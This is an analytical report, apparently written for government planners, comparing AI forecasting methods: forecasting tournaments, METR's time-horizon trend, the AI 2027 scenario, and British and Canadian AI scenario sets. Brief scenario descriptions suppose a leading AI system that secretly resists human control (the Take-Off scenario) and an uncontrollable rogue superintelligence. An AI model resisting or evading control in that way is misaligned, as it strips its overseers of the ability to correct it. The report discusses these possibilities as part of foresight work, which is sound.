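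Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in these objections, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts the most important one, that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 baseline ages. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Another problem is that forecasters can see the current market price on the platform questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's results, finds that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat that price. A ministry's own question will usually have no market price to start from.

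The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and bots the same new questions and hiding the people's answers. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question on 99 questions. The gap was too small to rule out chance. The gap had been 20.03 points in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the spring 2026 questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

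The gap between individuals was wider in spring, when nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed it by about 2. A ministry should therefore ask several systems and use the median forecast, which is still cheap.

People disagree about whether AI will become much better than humans at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical questions, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and the best people are already near that limit. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within about two years.

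Even without further progress, a small ministry can now afford forecasting work that only a large agency could afford before. At $8 a forecast, 40 questions cost $320, and asking them every week for a year costs about $16,600. This would suit an adaptive plan like those used in water management, where officials need to know when a signpost is getting close. The ministry would still need an official to write the questions and score the forecasts, since the published comparisons may not apply to its subject.

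Cheap computer-generated forecasts won't remove the main obstacles described by the American interviewees, only 8 per cent of whom blamed difficulty of use. Ministry leaders who aren't interested in a probability from 200 civil servants may be no more interested in one from a computer, though Alexander thinks people may find a precise figure more believable when a computer produces it.

### Questions that forecasters can't settle

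People will not later agree on the answer to "Will AI make Britain less secure?", so officials have to replace it with a question about something measurable, such as how many hospitals will close their emergency departments because of cyber attacks in a given year. Each replacement covers only part of the original concern, so a ministry could receive excellent forecasts about hospitals and still miss an attack on the banks.

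A good forecasting record is little help in judging forecasts of rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but nobody can tell from that one outcome whether their estimate was closer to the true risk or the world avoided a larger risk by luck.

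The Brier score also does little to discourage overconfidence about disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance receives a penalty of 0.98, and one who gave it 5 per cent receives 0.90. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which would give penalties of 4.6 and 3.0. A government that uses forecasts to prepare for catastrophes should use the logarithmic score, and keep plans for events that its best forecasters consider unlikely.

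The hardest questions for a ministry are often about what its own policy would cause. Comparing two conditional forecasts, one assuming the policy and one assuming no policy, can mislead badly. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to accelerate or stall, and the ministry builds its data centres in 80 per cent of cases when progress accelerates and 20 per cent when it stalls. Suppose also that, whether or not the ministry builds, productivity growth is strong in 60 per cent of cases with acceleration and 20 per cent without.

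A perfect forecaster would then give strong growth a 52 per cent chance if the ministry builds and a 28 per cent chance if it doesn't. The data centres have no effect in this example, but they would seem to raise the chance of strong growth by 24 percentage points. The difference arises because the decision to build is evidence that AI is advancing. Anyone who uses conditional forecasts to compare policies, as the RAND report recommends, needs to guard against this.

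Alexander suggests asking an AI system directly for the causal effect, since it has no money at stake and no reason to exploit the wording. But the ministry will either build or not build, so nobody can score the answer by observing what the other choice would have led to. If a policy can start in some regions before others, a trial would give the ministry better evidence than either kind of forecast.

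## Dated forecasts of AI progress, from expert panels to AI 2027

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from expert panels, surveys of AI researchers, extrapolated trends and single detailed scenarios, and their dates range from 2027 to the next century. None of these dates has arrived, so no forecaster has a track record on the question. But forecasters have also answered many smaller questions, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular test by a particular year, and those results are now coming in.

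### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they forecast the risks in these fields and tried to change each other's minds, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion.

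By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and because one surprise about the pace of AI would have spoiled all three forecasts, they are weaker evidence than three separate failures.

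The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, will run for three years, according to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Every month it collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. The surveys are fairly short. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each one in the first three rounds.

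The panel has made the same kind of error as the tournament's forecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent on the hard problems of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent within weeks of the survey closing. The improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest, because 33 per cent meant five problems out of 15 and earlier systems had already solved three between them.

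The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would, by the end of the year, complete 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

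In the same round, the institute asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert forecast 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast 2047.

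Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The same calculation gives about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from separate questions.

Panellists also had to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which gives a vague question a clear criterion for resolving it. Answers to this kind of question have been misreported before. In an early round, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. It first presented the answers as the probability of each outcome, then corrected its report after critics pointed out that a panellist who expects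 30 per cent of colleagues to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress very unlikely.

### The survey of AI researchers

The largest survey of this kind is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned AI researchers in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the respondents' median date for a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median in a similar survey a year earlier was 2060.

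When the researchers asked about the "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say part of the difference arises because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Adoption can't explain much of a 69-year gap, because few employers would wait that long to use machines that outperformed people at every task. More likely, respondents thought differently about tasks and whole occupations. Changes in framing moved the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

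Another reason to distrust the medians is that past forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, although this evidence comes from a small dataset. The 2023 survey and the expert panel in 2026 both gave dates 24 years away. In an older analysis of 95 predictions, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

The survey is also updated slowly, and in early 2026 its 2023 answers were still the latest from a survey on this scale. Officials can use it to see how widely researchers disagree, but not to judge whether last year's AI systems changed anyone's mind.

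### METR's time horizon

Trend extrapolation avoids opinion surveys by starting from measurements. METR's time horizon is the best-known example, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sets out the method in three steps:

1. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task.
2. They estimate how an AI system's chance of success changes with the length of the task.
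3. They read off the length at which that chance is 50 per cent, or another chosen level.

A system with a five-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, and it may finish them in minutes. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

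METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the organisation's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they were becoming too short to test the best systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. They found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months on average, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year.

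*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. For a planner, an error of that size would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months at the current rate, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If more capable people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

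Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same difficulty at every length. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in the time horizon was therefore easier to achieve, which would make the later growth more impressive.

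It is harder to tell whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks involve scarce resources or punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

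METR's newer tests partly support this criticism. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on several measures but warns that the speedup may not extend to work whose results are hard to check.

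OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later reported that agents inside the company succeeded on an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time on real research was therefore probably no more than about three hours in October, roughly a ninth of METR's best figure. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

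Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this kind of data to argue that extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. The second claim is the important one, because a constant ninefold gap would put real work only just over three doublings, or less than a year, behind METR's tasks. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. That is a few months of data from one company, but it is enough reason for a planner not to treat 27 hours as a description of ordinary office work.

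### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a dated story, in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small research group. They wrote it one period at a time, starting each period from where the last one ended. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, comments from more than 100 people, and separate quantitative forecasts of computing power and other factors.

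In AI 2027, coding agents speed up research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The research produces better agents, and AI overtakes people in 2027. The story has two endings. It reached senior officials quickly, and US Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Nobody has shown that it changed an American policy.

The group has graded its own predictions several times. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February progress was at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, and that the group then expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. By August, the group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of what it had predicted (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

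| Prediction in *AI 2027* | The group's verdict in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding by early 2026 | Close to what happened |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Close; one measure gave four months |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power | Still a reasonable estimate |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Probably not |
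| The public comes to see AI as a major issue | Largest error, though perhaps a poor choice of survey |

This is an unusually open record for a forecast of its kind, but the forecasters graded their own predictions, and for the August grading they dropped some older ones about test scores and computing power. The technical predictions did better than those about governments and the public, which a ministry would find hardest to make for itself.

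#### Disputes about the model

A timelines model supported the story's dates, but critics soon attacked it. In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected to its assumption that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The horizon becomes infinite in just over four years whether it starts at an hour or a second, so the assumption about the curve largely determines the date.

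The group has since conceded much of this. Its August update says that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, and that disagreement over the curve leads to vastly different forecasts. Lifland, one of the original model's main developers, had never fully trusted it. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. The story's timeline was therefore faster than both forecasts.

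The group replaced the model and later added other ways of estimating the date. It prefers one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated in August that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028.

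Other inputs are easy to defend. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. A METR study of developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought that figure too low. Starting from 1.2 with a five-month doubling time gives spring 2029. The group's three estimation methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, but all three relied on his own guesses about the inputs. The group admits in the update that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs to fit its existing views.

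#### The return to 2027

In November the group changed its forecast again. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the 11 weeks METR had spent inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI doing some of the research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

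In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI in 2027 that would make human researchers unnecessary at an AI company. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November.

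The spread understates the uncertainty, because several of the methods use the same data from Anthropic or the same METR estimate. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. He thinks much of the evidence was available months before and some people are now overreacting. The group's dates moved from 2029–2032 in February 2026 to 2027 in November, so a plan tied to either date would have needed rewriting within the year.

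#### What a single story does to a plan

Unlike a median date, a detailed story can show officials how AI progress might accelerate. *AI 2027* describes how automated coding could speed up research, which would then speed up the next round of coding. An official who has read it knows to ask how much of an AI company's research is done by its own AI systems. The August grading also shows that a precise story is easy to check, because readers can see which parts went wrong.

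The detail makes the whole story less likely, however convincing it feels. If a story depends on ten developments and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. A government that planned around *AI 2027* might have prepared for China to merge its AI projects in 2026 and neglected a future in which private companies in several countries advance together. British pandemic planners made a similar mistake by focusing on influenza. Zvi advises distrusting any plan that depends on the decisive events either happening or not happening in 2027.

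### Which signals are solid

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about AI timelines.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power used for training | High | Necessary for better AI, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and forecasters are unrepresentative |
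| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium | Could stop if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record; small changes in assumptions matter |
| Economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. Computing power deserves its rating because people can count chips and it has grown four- to sixfold a year for the leading models since 2010. Forecasters also agree more about physical inputs than about AGI. In the panel's late 2025 round, experts expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and superforecasters expected 86. These figures are more useful to the ministry planning data centres than any date for AGI.

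The high rating for investment is harder to accept as evidence about timelines, because Sarma and colleagues concede that the companies spending the most are often those making the boldest claims, and that some may spend only because they fear a rival. Forecasts have moved towards earlier dates, but unevenly. The Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the expert panel's rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in nine months.

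Sarma and colleagues also say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 has limited operational consequence. That may be true for a government building up expertise, which it should do in either case. It is wrong for a ministry whose new site takes three years to build, because the site would be ready in time for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

#### Different events under one name

Much of the spread in dates comes from differences in what people are forecasting.

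| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | The site's own AGI test, easier than many definitions | Median about 2033 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | Commercial AGI at limited cost | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
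| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Commercial AGI at limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% chance by 2116 |

The AI Futures Project forecasts when such a system will first exist, while the panel's definition requires a product on sale at a reasonable price. If a company built AGI and kept it private for a year, the project's forecast could prove right before the panel's definition was met. A security ministry needs the earlier date, because a dangerous system matters as soon as it exists, while an employment ministry has more use for a forecast of the economic effects.

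The forecasters also disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development and whether progress on tasks with checkable results will carry over to other tasks.

#### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of AI can alter what it describes. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which the industry turned into a target. METR's chart may be having a similar effect. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over their scores and that Wall Street investors study the chart closely. If companies train their systems to do well on tasks like METR's, the trend can continue while performance on real work improves more slowly. OpenAI's internal data would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it.

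A forecast can also prove wrong because people act on it. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow the development of frontier AI, and if governments responded to the forecast by enforcing a pause, the 2027 date would probably be wrong. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so an official who expects regulation, power shortages or a fall in investment has to add the delay separately.

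The sources also influence each other. METR works one floor below the AI Futures Project in Berkeley, and METR's report on Anthropic was the main cause of the group's November revision. An official who treated the report and the revision as separate evidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

### What to use at one, three and ten years

The gap between METR's two doubling times shows how quickly extrapolation loses its value. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

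| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 90 hours | 270 hours |
| After 3 years | About 6 months' work | About 14 years' work |
| After 10 years | About 2,000 years' work | About 150 million years' work |

The two rates give one-year projections that differ by a factor of three, and both imply that AI will handle software tasks of more than two working weeks at least half the time. A planner can use that range, with a large discount for work whose results are hard to check. The panel's median is a poor substitute for such questions because it has repeatedly been too low. Even a METR researcher who made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January found them "much too conservative" a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

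One-year forecasts also work well as signposts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revisit any plan based on long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. Going from 27-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks takes 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at the current rate. A ministry that adopts this signpost should decide now whether success on METR's tasks is enough or whether it wants to see the same result in real projects.

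Three years out, the extrapolations differ by a factor of nearly 30, and the experts disagree at least as much. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the expert panel's answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Even allowing for the different milestones, credible estimates fall on both sides of the data-centre ministry's two-thirds threshold, so they can't justify building everything at once. They support spending on things that would be useful under either view, and on keeping the second half of the site available.

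Over ten years, extrapolation produces absurd figures, and the forecast dates for AGI mostly reflect each forecaster's preferred assumptions. A plan that runs to 2036 has to work whether AGI arrives in the first two years or not at all. The forecasts justify planning for both cases, but they contain very little about what a hospital, a tax office or an army would face in either, so officials need scenarios to work that out.

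## AI scenario sets made for the British and Canadian governments

Scenario writers try to describe things that hospital managers and tax officials can't learn from a predicted date for AGI, such as who will read the scans and how much income tax people will still pay. The British government has published two sets of AI scenarios, both with help from many experts. Canadian officials co-hosted a one-day workshop on AI and national security, and a separate government team wrote scenarios about everyday life with AI.

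### How GO-Science got from 32 futures to five

GO-Science consulted experts on its first set of scenarios between April and September 2023. The UK government published a summary, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, in October, shortly before Britain hosted the international AI safety summit. The summary calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", partly because forecasts can miss the effects of regulation, public attitudes and the combination of several AI systems. The experts also disagreed too much to support a single forecast. Their estimates of when a first form of AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive.

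The full report, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), carries the date January 2024, but GO-Science did not publish it until April 2025. Over 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews. The work had four stages:

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI will be able to improve itself, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.
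2. It gave each of the five an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, these were control by a few large companies and open availability.
3. Two outcomes on each of five axes make 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team removed those that did not hold together, which left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five.
4. The team wrote a detailed story for each.

The third stage used morphological analysis, in which people judge outcomes two at a time instead of assessing a whole imagined world. Five axes make ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so people make 40 judgements in total. Rejecting one combination removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three axes each have two possible outcomes.

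Some combinations of outcomes conflict with the experts' views on which outcomes fit together. An example would be a future in which AI is highly capable, openly available and safe, but few people use it and countries do not cooperate. The experts thought highly capable AI fitted best with control by large companies and with weaker safety. They also linked open availability to weaker safety, because authorities would find openly available AI harder to regulate. They expected safe AI to go with heavy use and international cooperation. This future therefore goes against the experts' views on five of its ten pairs of outcomes, and a scenario writer would have to explain all five.

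A future can be possible even if it conflicts with the experts' expectations. One of the five chosen scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, combined high capability with open availability. In the scenario, this happened because independent developers found a way to link several smaller AI systems that needed less computing power and data. If the team had applied the experts' preferences as strict rules, it would have excluded a future worth preparing for.

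The method is therefore more orderly than a free discussion, but it still depends on judgement at every stage. Another group could have chosen different axes, rejected different pairs or voted for different stories. The think tank CFG, which also combined morphological analysis with expert opinion to write AI scenarios, acknowledges its approach may not suit other studies.

GO-Science acknowledged that it had prepared the first set quickly for the summit and might have missed evidence or points of view. It had also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would take government action, and the scenarios assumed no new British policy. The set was therefore good for exposing dangers, but less useful to a department that wanted to know what it would have to do to achieve a successful future.

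### The 2026 scenarios

For the second set, published in June 2026, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) kept the original framework but separated job losses from the use of AI, since a technology can spread widely without replacing many workers. This gave it six critical uncertainties. It also replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5. Thirteen government departments and bodies took part in the workshops, and GO-Science thanks 16 outside experts by name, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle.

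GO-Science built on its first set of scenarios rather than starting again from all 15,625 (5⁶) combinations that six five-point scales allow. Four of the new scenarios have a close predecessor in the first set. The fifth, Augmented Growth, is new and gives a better balance of risks and opportunities.

The scores in the table are for capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation, in that order.

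| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Economy and society | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth; job losses mainly in junior and routine roles; defences contain most harm | 1, 3, 4, 1, 1, 3 |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn, but many companies and countries have the best systems | Considerable growth; layoffs in the most exposed sectors; frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks | 1, 5, 2, 3, 3, 2 |
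| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom; people still supervise most work; unemployment stays stable | 3, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5 |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth, but two American companies dominate | Unemployment as in a recession; profits go abroad; tax revenue falls | 3, 1, 4, 5, 4, 1 |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Very fast growth with mass unemployment; the leading AI system secretly resists human control | 5, 2, 1, 4, 5, 1 |

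A score of 1 is the lowest plausible result for 2030. Even in Slow Burn, which scores 1 for both capability and adoption, AI is better than it was in 2026 and people use it widely. The scores are approximate. Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the scenario itself but 2 in an annex listing the changes since the first set.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair for a finance ministry because AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, most companies use AI to produce more with the same staff, and wages and spending rise. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate work that people could do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Spending falls, which cancels nearly all the expected growth. To tell which future was coming, a ministry would need to follow hiring, wages and where AI companies book their profits, as well as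 what AI can do.

None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in every scenario where AI at least matches most people, although GO-Science concedes that law, cost or organisational habits could keep adoption low. A hospital trust with old computer systems might consider that combination the most likely future. The set also has no scenario in which AI takes off and stays under control, so a department cannot use it to examine who should be allowed to direct such a system.

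### Whether AI has already overtaken the slowest scenario

AI capability advances most slowly in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In both, progress slows after 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and completes software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. It still struggles to produce new insights, finish open-ended tasks and retain skills it learns during use, and people sometimes have to step in.

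Part of this has happened four years early. METR's figure for November 2026 is 27 hours, which is more than three working days, although the best systems succeed at tasks of that length only half the time.

AI has already done more in mathematics than the slow account describes. In May 2026, a month before GO-Science published the scenarios, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof is a new insight by any reasonable standard. GO-Science names mathematics as a field in which AI far outperforms experts only in its middle trajectory for 2030, which underlies the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios.

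The slow account has held up better for work that a computer cannot check, which METR's newer tests found AI systems still do poorly. The Erdős result does not show that AI can negotiate, set an organisation's goals or remember what it learned last month.

Slow Burn is therefore still a reasonable low case for a social care department, whose work is largely relationships and judgement. It is too low for a department that relies on encryption or funds mathematical research. That department can keep the scenario's economics and politics and replace the paragraph on capability, which is much quicker than commissioning a new set of scenarios.

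### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry, met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. They sent out a background paper in advance so that participants could spend the day on what the scenarios would mean for Canada.

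The scenarios come from three variables, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, set out as follows:

- **Capability gain** has five levels. At the lowest, AI in 2030 is barely better than when they wrote. At the highest, it is a superintelligence that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.
- **Controllability** is either high or low.
- **The number of leading developers** is many, two or one.

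Multiplying 5 by 2 by 3 gives 30 combinations, nearly as many as the British team started with. Cass-Beggs and da Mota then chose five, mainly for their potential to reveal neglected dangers.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Wider adoption, stronger cyber defences |
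| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks; one breakthrough away from AGI | People gradually lose their part in decisions | Coordinated regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between the powers that own them | Agreements to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperation so that it serves everyone |
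| Rogue Superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Human extinction | International action to prevent its development |

GO-Science removed futures that seemed incoherent, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected theirs for different reasons. They kept a scenario in which a superintelligence obeys its owners, even though they consider it highly unlikely on a short timeline, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They left out AGI as an end point because they expect that stage to be brief, since anyone who had one such system could run many copies at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. They also call AI Stall highly unrealistic, but include it to separate the effects of wider use from those of better technology.

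These choices suit security officials, whose job includes preparing for unlikely disasters, but they also make the set lopsided. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, and none describes AGI arriving slowly enough for governments to adapt. Most of the suggested responses call for international cooperation, and the think tank created its Global AI Risks Initiative, which Cass-Beggs directs, to advance international governance of AI. Cooperation may well be the right response, but a set built around global dangers was always likely to favor it.

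### Policy Horizons Canada's scenes from 2035

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight team, published *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. Its staff reviewed the literature, consulted government analysts and decision-makers, and held long conversations with AI experts. They developed four scenarios from 20 insights about AI that they had already published.

In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and personal assistants follow people through schools, shops and stations, and many people have given up on privacy. In "Wired for connection", people let AI agents choose their friends and partners. In "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions have rushed to use unreliable AI, and people have no way to correct its mistakes. The fourth scenario is called "Automation's ripples and riptides".

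The team illustrates them with invented objects, several of them dated 2035. A school dashboard shows a mother that her son fidgets 32.7 per cent more than his classmates. In a comic strip, a woman cannot rent a flat because her last landlord's AI system flagged her brother's babysitting visits as suspicious. A park sign warns visitors not to ask AI what to do about a bear.

An official who sets rules for housing or schools could learn more from the rental story than from any account of superintelligence, because it raises specific questions about who has to tell the tenant why she was refused and who can correct the record. The scenarios are less suited to comparing two budgets, since they contain no scores and no measure of how capable AI has become. Policy Horizons Canada says they do not provide specific policy guidance.

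### Time, people and use

| | GO-Science, first set | GO-Science, second set | Ottawa workshop | Policy Horizons Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Expert work April–September 2023; summary October 2023; full report April 2025 | June 2026 | One day in March 2025; report 2026 | February 2026 |
| Participants | Over 70 experts | 13 government bodies, 16 named outside experts, project team of nine | About 30 | Officials and AI experts; no total given |
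| Output | Five scenarios on five axes, with public reactions | Five scored scenarios, with instructions for use | Five scenarios with policy recommendations | Four scenarios with comics, stories and mock documents |
| Documented use | Policy stress tests across government | Health department's adaptation | Discussion by security officials | Meant to prompt discussion |

The workshop took about 30 person-days, not counting the background paper, the facilitators' preparation or the final report. It certainly took less work to reach a first discussion this way, but people who did not attend had to wait at least nine months for the report. The baseline had moved by then. One table still describes a stall as AI in 2030 being similar to AI in 2025, while the scenario itself compares 2030 with 2026.

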